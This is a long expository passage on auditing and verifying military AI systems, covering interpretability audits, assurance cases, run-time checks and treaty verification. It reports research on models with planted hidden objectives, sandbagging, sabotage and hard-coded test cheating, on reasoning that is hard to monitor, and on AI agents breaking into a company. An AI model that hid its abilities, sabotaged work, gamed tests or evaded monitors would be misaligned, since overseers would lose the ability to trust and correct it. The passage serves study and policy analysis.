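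The sparse autoencoder is one of the main interpretability tools. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject, such as regulation. An auditor can see which features are active and use them to form a hypothesis.

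However, a feature's meaning is not always clear. In the rebuilt model, one feature became active when the model exploited several quite different flaws, and also when it processed the training documents that described them. This looks like a trace of the hidden objective, although in the model before this training, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry. The researchers already knew the objective when they found the feature, and they did not test whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know the objective.

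### Later audits of hidden behaviour

A larger comparison gives less support to inside access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 language models by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours with four combinations of training methods. One behaviour was a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which would be a serious fault in software that assessed Russian compliance with a treaty. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

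| Agent's tools | Share of investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote varied openings for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tool needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that needed it raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on the easiest group of models to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. The changes meant to make models honest hindered the audits because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

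These results contradict the 2025 experiment less than they seem to, because none of the agent's tools could search the training data. The agent also failed to understand some of the evidence it had. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers needed to pass the tests. An autoencoder showed features related to the format of competition problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A human auditor could make the same mistake. Someone who learned that a launcher detector responds strongly to fences would still have to realise that the rival might park a launcher outside a fence.

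Two blind trials show how much audit results depend on whether a model conceals its behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors with inside access correctly judged whether a model was hiding its abilities for only one model in five, and for two in five when they could also retrain the models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent correctly separated three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work from two harmless ones. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to evade an audit, and the agent alone identified only one of them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that some hidden behaviours also survive standard safety training.

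The access an auditor needs also depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) varied the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when auditors estimated whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive when they had to detect whether a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Auditors detecting lies by language models gained most from the first internal layer they could read, and deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

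Auditors may not get the access they need even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

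### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read it without knowing the model's internals. In their May 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways urge the Pentagon to preserve this reasoning for decision-support systems. They also suggest that purchasing rules could make suppliers declare any limits on how well they can interpret the model and require the written reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

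Written reasoning can reveal an assumption that nobody suspected. In Touchent's nuclear game, Claude's reasoning showed that it had given deaths no weight, which could not be seen from its decision to launch. In the sabotage trial, some of the models wrote out their intention explicitly.

Written reasoning may be becoming less useful as evidence. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. An armed force that relied on written reasoning to audit a system could therefore lose some of that ability when it upgraded the model. The Pentagon aims to field new models within 30 days of release, which would leave little time to notice the loss.

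A contract clause requiring faithful reasoning would also be hard to enforce, because unfaithful reasoning can be as clear and plausible as faithful reasoning. Testers can partly check for it with a counterfactual test. If a model writes that it advised waiting because the rival had announced a missile test, testers can delete the announcement and ask again. If the advice stays the same, either the stated reason was false or another reason was sufficient by itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways are right that the records should be kept, since storing text costs little and auditors can use suspicious passages to decide where to look. Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence than finding a suspicious passage, especially for a model that is hard to monitor.

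### Design records

Some assumptions are easier to find in the developers' design records than in the data or the model. A detector's threshold is just a number, but the requirement, meeting notes or test plan may explain why someone chose it. An auditor who reads a requirement to "detect launchers at known bases" can ask how the ministry knows it has found all the bases.

Records can also show who decided how much weight to give each kind of error. For example, detector A, which misses 10 of 100 launchers and raises 30 false alarms, has almost the same F1 score as detector B, which misses 30 and raises one. If a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, A's weighted error total is 80 and B's is 151. If a false alarm counts five times as much as a miss, the totals are 160 for A and 35 for B. An auditor who finds no record of a decision about these weights can raise the question with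 the officials responsible for it.

Simulator settings are worth checking because a single one can produce an impressive result. Suppose a program that plans satellite searches finds 90 per cent of the launchers at bases and 10 per cent of those elsewhere. If the simulated launchers are at base 95 per cent of the time, the program finds 86 per cent of all launchers. If the auditor changes that setting to 50 per cent, the program finds only half of them. The auditor could learn from the design records whether the 95 per cent setting came from observation or from a contractor's guess.

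People mostly write down decisions they argued about, so an assumption the whole team shared may not be recorded. Engineers may also write the justification for a choice after making it. Interviews can help with both problems, particularly if the auditor asks what would have to be true about the rival for the system to fail.

### An assurance case for a launcher classifier

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptable for a defined use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes one common type, the safety case, as an assessable argument that risks are low enough.

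Suppose a treaty allows each side 60 nuclear-armed mobile launchers and any number of conventional ones. A monitoring agency wants to count the nuclear ones from satellite images, and its developers claim that their classifier separates nuclear from conventional launchers. The figures in this example are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The program finds launchers | It found 480 of 500 in images kept out of training | Whether it finds launchers unlike those in the images |
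| It gives them the same labels as the analysts | Its labels matched for 465 of the 480 | Whether the analysts were right |
| The analysts' labels are right | Two analysts agreed, using the same list of nuclear bases | Whether the list is right |
| Nuclear and conventional launchers look different from above | None | Everything |

The main claim depends on the last sub-claim, which nothing supports. Some missiles can carry either kind of warhead, and their launchers may look the same from above whichever kind they carry. Yet the program matched the analysts' labels 97 per cent of the time, so it must have been using something in the pictures. It may have learned to recognise the fences and guard posts of the bases on the list.

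The error could hide a violation. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and has put nuclear warheads on the 50 at listed bases and on 20 of the others. A program that reproduced the analysts' labels perfectly would count 50 nuclear launchers, which is within the limit of 60, although the true number is 70.

The developers could narrow the claim to "this program recognises launchers at bases that analysts believe to be nuclear". The evidence supports that narrower claim, and an official who read it would know not to treat the count as proof of compliance. If the treaty allowed inspections, the agency could instead look for the missing evidence on the ground. Inspectors with neutron detectors who checked five randomly chosen launchers at the unlisted bases would have a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. This would work only if the warheads were on the missiles that day, so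 a state that stores its warheads separately would pass the inspection.

### When a case confirms what its authors believe

Critics object that people write assurance cases to support a conclusion they have already reached. The developers in the example might have been so sure that nuclear launchers stay at the listed bases that they never wrote the last row of the table. The other three rows would still have looked like a complete argument.

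In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had fatally undermined the safety case. He found that people had treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

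One remedy is to have a separate team write the opposing case, in this example the best argument that the program can't tell the launchers apart. The team needs its own access to the data and records, and managers who will reward it for finding faults. Before each test, developers can also write down what result would make them give up the sub-claim, so they can't explain away a bad one.

An agency could also test its reviewers by planting false assumptions in a copy of the case, much as Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a model. Software engineers use a similar method, called error seeding, to estimate how many faults remain in a program. If reviewers find six of ten planted assumptions and nine genuine ones, they have probably found about 60 per cent of the genuine ones, which would mean there are about 15 in total and six still undiscovered. But this estimate assumes that planted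 and genuine assumptions are equally hard to find. The genuine ones are probably harder to find, because someone at the agency had to think of every planted one.

### Run-time checks

An assumption that is true when auditors approve a system may later become false. A run-time check is a small program that tests for this while the system is in use. Its developers choose a stated assumption, find something measurable that would change if the assumption failed, and decide how the system should respond, for example by warning the operator or by no longer giving advice.

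The display that marks fast-approaching objects as threats depends on the assumption that no airliners fly nearby. Airliners broadcast their identity and position, so a check could monitor those signals and warn the operator when an airliner came within range. In the US Air Force experiment of 2021, a check that compared each image's viewing angle with the angles in the training data would have flagged the new images, even though the program still reported high confidence.

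Other checks test for changes in a system's output. Suppose the launcher classifier normally labels 40 per cent of launchers as nuclear, but labels 60 of the next 100 that way. Chance alone would usually move the figure by about 5 percentage points, so a rise of 20 points should trigger a warning. The rival might have deployed more nuclear launchers, or snow might have made the conventional bases look different, but the warning would not identify the cause.

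Adding more checks produces more false warnings. If a system has 50 independent checks and each gives a false warning on one day in 100, there is about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false warning on any given day. Operators who see false warnings that often will soon start to ignore them.

Run-time checks can test only assumptions that someone has named. If the rival put nuclear warheads on launchers at an unlisted base, the images would look just like the training images and the share of nuclear labels would not change, so none of these checks would give a warning. Even if someone had named the assumption, a check could not test it, because satellite images do not show whether a launcher is carrying a nuclear warhead.

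### What governments want from suppliers

A government that buys a system depends on the supplier for data, records and run-time checks. In 2025 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) asked participants at five regional meetings which assurances they would seek from a supplier. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) reports the results. Participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems during an escalating conflict. For each system, they chose three priorities from a list of ten.

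For electronic warfare equipment, reliability, access to pre-deployment information and control over maintenance received the most votes. For a swarm of surveillance drones, the top choices were reliability and regular performance reviews. For decision-support software, they were performance reviews and access to pre-deployment information. The table shows some of the votes for that software as rounded shares of each region's total.

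| Measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and the Caribbean | West Asia and the Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 17% | 18% | 16% | 19% | 18% |
| Full information from before deployment | 17% | 15% | 3% | 15% | 13% |
| Tools for investigating incidents | 7% | 11% | 19% | 15% | 15% |
| Independent third-party review | 2% | 1% | 16% | 11% | 4% |

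Access to pre-deployment information would help most with hidden assumptions, because it covers the training data, the test methods and the system's laboratory history. Afina describes support for such access as consistently high, but it received only 3 per cent of the votes in Europe and North America. This low figure may mean little, since only about ten people voted there, judging by the percentages, and Afina cautions that the results do not represent regional positions.

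None of the ten measures would have required a supplier to state the assumptions its system depends on. But in discussion, participants asked for transparency about training data and labelling, and some suggested that systems should notify operators when they do not perform as expected.

Independent review received few votes overall, although some participants thought it could supply expertise their governments lacked. Their main worry was confidentiality. To address this, they suggested vetting reviewers thoroughly, giving the work to another government department or a parliamentary body, or finding technical ways to protect secrets during a review.

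## Sharing evidence between rival states

A government can let its own auditors read a military AI system's training data, design records and test results. A rival verifying a limit on the system could learn just as much from them, but could also use that knowledge to defeat the system in a war. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state that allows it. Coe and Vaynman regard this trade-off as the main reason arms control is so rare.

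Two rival states can agree on access only if M ≤ L, where M is the least access that would satisfy the monitoring state and L is the most access that the other state can safely give. If M is greater than L, they cannot reach an agreement even if both intend to comply. The inequality is a simplification, since no single number can capture real access.

Governments have some reason to fear inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations teams searched Iraq for banned weapons, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. A government that remembers this might keep inspectors out even if it has no banned weapons.

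The size of the problem depends on the technology. Daley cites Vaynman's work with Tristan Volpe, which compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and inspectors can find out which only by entering a plant full of commercial secrets. Weapons software is closer to the fermenter. The only difference between a network that sorts lorries at a port and one that selects targets may be the images used to train it, and nobody can see that difference from outside.

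### What a rival gains from a known assumption

A rival that learns of a false assumption in a military AI system may be able to make the system useless, whereas learning how many missiles a base holds would help it plan an attack but would not stop the missiles from working. Suppose a detector finds 98 per cent of uncovered launchers but only 20 per cent of those under a certain kind of netting. If one launcher in ten has that netting and the rest are uncovered, the detector finds about 90 per cent of the force. If the rival then puts the netting over every launcher, the detector finds only 20 per cent.

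A rival could also use a known assumption to cause false alarms or hide a real threat. If it knew that a display used the 300-knot rule to tell missiles from drones, it could send harmless drones at 310 knots and a missile at 290. In treaty monitoring, it could park lorries the same length as missile launchers inside a fence, wait for the accusation and then invite journalists to photograph the lorries. After a few such episodes, other governments might not believe the accuser when it found real launchers.

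RAND Europe is among the institutes that study adversarial AI, the ways an opponent can deceive, corrupt or copy an AI system. Some evidence helps an attacker more than other evidence. Anyone who has a detector's parameters can calculate which small change to a picture would lower its "launcher" score most. The training data show which conditions the detector was rarely trained on. Even a table of test results, broken down by season and terrain, can help an opponent work out where to hide launchers.

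Governments may overestimate how much they gain by keeping their detectors' weaknesses secret. A picture altered to fool one network often fools another trained on similar data, so a rival can develop such pictures using its own network. The owner can also repair known weaknesses. A government that had retrained its detector on images of camouflage netting could show a rival the old test results at little risk, although those results would describe a version no longer in use.

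### Managed access

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. Random selection is effective because the host cannot know which rooms to clean up. If 5 of 50 rooms contain evidence of a violation and inspectors choose 10 at random, they have a 69 per cent chance of entering at least one room with evidence.

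The method could help verify compliance with the treaty clause that forbids engagement without human authorisation. Inspectors would watch a crew in an unannounced exercise with the radar picture covered and only the approval log visible. They would learn whether an officer approves each target or signs one approval for the whole day, and also something about how fast the crew works. They would have to trust that the log was complete, that the covers hid nothing relevant, and that the crew worked the same way when unobserved.

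States have more experience with managed access than with any other way of protecting secrets during an inspection. The inspectors who looked into one Soviet missile canister at each visit used a simple form of it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency may agree to it at nuclear sites. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a mock weapon, while British officials played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. States have less experience with managed access in serious disputes. In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection.

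Hiding part of a neural network from inspectors is much harder than covering part of a room. The same parameters that enable a network to recognise a civilian lorry may also make it easy to fool with netting, so the owner cannot reveal the ability while hiding the weakness. Managed access therefore suits the procedures and equipment around a model better than the model itself.

### Information barriers

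An information barrier measures something secret and reveals only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. In the nuclear version, a detector records the gamma rays from a container. The full measurement could reveal how the warhead inside is built, so a computer in the same sealed box compares it with agreed thresholds and switches on a green or red light. American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian specialists at Los Alamos in 2000, using a plutonium component from a nuclear weapon. Britain and Norway later built one together. No arms-control treaty appears to have put an information barrier into routine use.

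Both states have to trust the box that measures the warhead. The warhead's owner worries that the box stores or transmits the measurement, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show green whatever it measures. Building the box jointly helps with both worries. The owner can also supply several identical boxes and let the inspector choose which to use and which to take apart. If the owner rigs five boxes out of ten, to have an even chance that a rigged one is used, an inspector who takes apart three at random will pick at least one rigged box 92 per cent of the time. The inspector still has to recognise the rigging, which may be harder in a modern chip than in a simple circuit.

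For an AI system, the box would be a computer in a guarded room. The owner would load the model, the inspectors would load the test cases, and the computer would print only "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues want small computing centres that both sides can physically secure, but list building them as work still to be done. The owner would risk more than in the nuclear case, because if the barrier failed, the rival could get a working copy of the whole model.

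### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The idea comes from cryptography, but it is easier to follow in the version for warheads that Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in 2014. A host has a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and wants to prove that a second object is identical to it. A beam of neutrons passes through each object onto a set of detectors.

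Suppose 300 neutrons get through the genuine warhead at one spot. Before the measurement, the host secretly loads the detector at that spot with a count of 700, and at every other spot with whatever count will also bring the total to 1,000. A genuine warhead then gives a reading of 1,000 everywhere, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. If the second object is a fake that lets 400 neutrons through at the first spot, the total there is 1,100.

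The host could try to hide the fake by loading its detector with 600. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. If the sets differ, there is an even chance that they are swapped, giving readings of 900 for the genuine warhead and 1,100 for the fake. A host who cheats in five rounds has one chance in 32 of escaping detection. Researchers at Princeton tested a version of the method on patterns of metal cubes and published the results in 2016.

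Inspectors can check an AI model using a mathematical proof instead of detectors. The owner first gives them the model's cryptographic fingerprint, which commits the owner to that model. The inspectors should supply test cases only after this, because the owner could otherwise train the model to pass them. The owner then runs the test in private and produces a file proving that a model with that fingerprint gave at least the agreed number of correct answers. The inspectors can check the file without seeing the model or its individual answers.

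The inspectors have to trust the mathematics, which experts have studied for decades, and the program that produces the proof, which may be new and contain errors. They also need to know that the weapon runs the same model, which the proof cannot show but attestation might. The proving method often requires rounding the model's numbers, so the model in the proof may behave slightly differently from the one in service.

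Researchers have produced such proofs for networks that classify photographs. In 2024 a team at the University of Waterloo reported proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, one machine would need about a month for 3,000 test cases, but several machines could share the work and newer methods may be faster. There appears to be no public example of a state using such a proof to verify anything about a weapon.

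### What a proof leaves unproved

A proof that a model passed a test does not show that the test's assumptions are correct. For example, engineers could prove that a program for estimating nuclear yields passed a test on Nevada explosions, but the program could still be wrong about explosions in Kazakhstan. Secrecy could make such an error harder to find. An inspector who saw the test data might notice that every explosion was in Nevada, but one who received only the proof would need to have asked beforehand where the explosions took place. The warhead method has a similar weakness, because it shows that two objects match but not that the reference warhead is real.

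Repeated questions can also reveal secret information. If a rival knows that a display's speed threshold lies within a range of 512 knots, it can find the threshold to within one knot by asking nine yes-or-no questions, because each answer halves the range. A zero-knowledge proof would not prevent this, because it protects everything except the answers, and the nine answers together reveal the threshold.

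The owner could refuse to answer such narrow questions and agree to reveal only whether the model passed a large mixed test. This protects the owner but may hide the fault the inspectors are looking for. If 30 of 3,000 test images show civilian vehicles under netting and the model mistakes all 30 for launchers, it can still score 99 per cent and pass a test that requires 98. The inspectors could require a separate pass for each kind of case, but a failure would then tell them which kind to exploit. In these examples, the evidence about compliance is also the secret, so no equipment can give inspectors the evidence without revealing the secret.

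### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues in an August 2026 article that better monitoring can narrow the range of agreements that rival states would accept. His example is a treaty under which the United States and China would declare all AI training runs above a certain size and let monitors follow them. The example concerns large general-purpose models, but the reasoning could apply to any evidence that a rival can analyse.

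Software that detects a forbidden training run would probably find other information in the same data. Monthly reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and fault reports might show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and power consumption. It could also store the data and analyse them years later with better software, so a state that agrees to share data today has to guess what future systems could infer from them.

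An invented example shows the effect on the inequality M ≤ L. The numbers are the reports one state gives the other each year.

| Situation | Fewest reports the monitor needs (M) | Most reports the other state will give (L) | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| Better analysis, with no new fears | 30 | 60 | Yes, more easily |
| Better analysis, with fear of what it may reveal | 30 | 25 | No |

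Better software let the monitor work with fewer reports, but the other state reduced what it was willing to share by even more. Daley thinks domestic politics can then make the problem worse. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that instruments alone never determined how much verification was adequate. If a state restricts its data, opponents of the agreement can use the remaining uncertainty to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

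Daley's argument is theoretical, and he cites no case in which better analysis ended a negotiation. The Reagan administration's demand for more accurate yield estimates fits his account of rising standards. But in the 1970s, satellites that could count missiles helped make the SALT agreements possible because neither side had to admit inspectors. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty also entered into force after monitoring had improved. Daley accepts that remote sensors can reduce the need for intrusive visits, but calls this "only half of the ledger".

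Daley's main proposal is that monitoring should be "filterable". The technical body that runs it would state what each method can reveal beyond whether a state is complying. It would also test how much information leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines sources, and limit how long anyone may keep the data. The inspected state would receive records of what monitors collected and passed on. This leak test would expose the nine-question method for finding a speed threshold. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but not in a whole system facing a hostile state. These rules cannot control what a rival infers from its own intelligence.

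He also wants independent groups to test claims that a rival could evade monitoring. The parties would agree beforehand on what a hypothetical cheater could do, disclose who paid for the tests and have others repeat them. A panel with security clearances would handle sensitive tests and publish its conclusions without the methods. This could stop a politician from blocking an agreement by describing a method of evasion that nobody has tested. The process works only if both governments trust the panel.

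### Two decades of joint testing

Daley's model for joint work is the Group of Scientific Experts, which the disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976, when there was no treaty banning all nuclear tests and little prospect of one. Seismologists from East and West designed a system for exchanging earthquake records. In a large trial in 1984, dozens of countries sent measurements from their stations to shared data centres. A second trial in 1991 added the full recordings, and a third, which began in 1995, served as a prototype for the international data centre now in Vienna. When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the mid-1990s, they could use methods that their own scientists had tested. The treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring system is operating.

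The group's mandate excluded judging whether the system would be good enough to verify a test ban. Scientists could therefore agree on what a network of stations would detect while their governments still disagreed about how much detection was enough. Separating the technical and political questions in this way would also suit military AI. For example, American and Chinese engineers could each try to distinguish a mock air-defence battery that requires approval for each target from one that requires only a daily signature, and then compare which inspection methods worked. Because the batteries would be mock-ups, neither side would have to show the other a real weapon.

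Sharing evidence about military AI would be harder than sharing seismic data. Seismologists could practise on the thousands of earthquakes that occur every year, and a country that shares its recording of one reveals little about its weapons. Military AI has no equivalent, and a shared test on real systems would expose the assumptions that states want to hide. A two-decade process would also be far too long for software, because any model used in the first trial would be obsolete by the second. Daley therefore proposes short cycles that both sides can revise, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

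### What states have accepted so far

Governments have been more willing to make general promises about military AI than to share evidence. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By the end of 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The declaration asks states to test military AI throughout its life and to keep its data sources and design procedures open to audit by their own defence personnel. It does not ask them to show the results to anyone else, and it has no legal force.

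At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed 20 principles that include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and robust testing, according to a Reuters story carried by Asia Financial. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed them, but the United States and China did not. Signatories also agreed to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", so each state can decide how much to reveal. About 60 states, including the United States, had backed a vaguer text in Seoul in 2024. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restraining themselves more than their adversaries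 do.

In 2024, the United States and China agreed bilaterally that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to continue a dialogue about AI risks. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these steps include no verification or enforcement and do not restrict what either country builds. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals.

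If AI agents escaped from a test in one country and broke into military computers in the other, a quick message through such a channel might prevent the victim from treating the break-in as an attack. The victim would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government could use a real accident as cover for a deliberate threat, as a language model sometimes planned to do in Payne's simulated crises. The sender could support its account with the system's logs, but these might reveal how the system works and where it fails.

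States can also use talks about risk to collect intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value such talks for their insight into China's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities". Because this view is public, Chinese officials may decide to say less.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September, China's commerce ministry said, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House announced that the next exchange would follow by November. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in September that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. Sharing test methods reveals less than sharing results,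 but it still shows a rival which cases a country does not test.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next meeting, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming. There appears to be no public confirmation that it took place.

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should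 ensure that AI stays under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a person's approval of a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. Under the wording of Bessent's promise, an officer who signed one approval in the morning would probably count as involved, even if software chose every target for the rest of the day. The promise is therefore weaker than the clause requiring human authorisation for each engagement, and it would be harder to verify because "major" and "involved" have no agreed meaning.

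### The case against AI arms control

Opponents of AI arms control can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add verification, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley blames disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, and he thinks the technology made them harder to settle. Military AI is likewise hard to tell from civilian AI, and private companies develop much of it.

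The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial model for verifying military AI, since it also covers a large civilian industry and its inspectors regularly visit commercial plants. Those inspectors can look for listed chemicals and measure them, but nobody has a comparable list for software, and a state can copy or delete a program much more easily than it can hide a factory.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a broader case against AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation. They argue that treating AI as a class of weapon to be counted and capped is a category error, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home,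 while China's ruling party would ignore it. China is behind in advanced chips and models, so they think it would gain from any rule that slowed the United States. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, manufacturing tools and skilled people.

Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing most of their claims about verification, and that they edited it. The claims may still be true, but the section mostly asserts that inspection is impossible and does not examine the methods researchers have proposed. Baker and colleagues examine those methods in detail and conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI. They accept that researchers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology this would require, so the two positions are closer on present technology than they seem. Their scheme does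 not cover small programs inside weapons, where the sceptics' doubts are much harder to answer.

The sceptics' historical argument is only partly right. The Soviet Union did cheat on arms control, and not only on biological weapons. In 1989 its foreign minister admitted that a radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But American satellites had found the radar six years earlier, and the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it. The charge that the Soviet Union broke the Threshold Test Ban Treaty depended heavily on a false assumption about rock. Dodge and Hochberg also claim that treaties made it harder for the United States to learn about the weapons covered. The test-site experiment of 1988 and the missile inspections of 1989 made it easier, by letting American specialists take measurements inside Soviet bases.

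Their example of the Versailles Treaty is more persuasive. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the treaty by rearming but did nothing effective about it, so better monitoring would not have helped. Daley takes a similar view of AI and wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the penalties are, starting with extra inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, so that the monitoring state would not have to prove what the other side was hiding. These measures still depend on governments being willing to act.

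China's supposed enthusiasm for arms control is harder to assess. If Beijing saw every AI agreement as a way to constrain law-abiding rivals, it might have been expected to sign the February 2026 text, but it did not. This is weak evidence against that view, because the text was non-binding and the United States had also refused to sign it.

Export controls do not remove the need for verification either. Dodge and Hochberg report that Singapore charged three men over the alleged misdirection of servers containing restricted chips, and that at least 11 Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. To enforce the controls, the United States has to find out where chips are and who is using them. This requires many of the same tools as verifying a treaty, but without the other side's cooperation. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported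 chips could let governments replace some blanket bans with narrower rules.

Daley agrees with the sceptics that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If a country expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage, it has little reason to let a rival monitor its progress. It may still want to prevent a war that starts with a false alarm, because such a war would threaten it as much as its rival. Agreements to announce tests, report accidents or require a person's approval before each shot would have little effect on the race for better models, though requiring approval would slow forces somewhat in battle.
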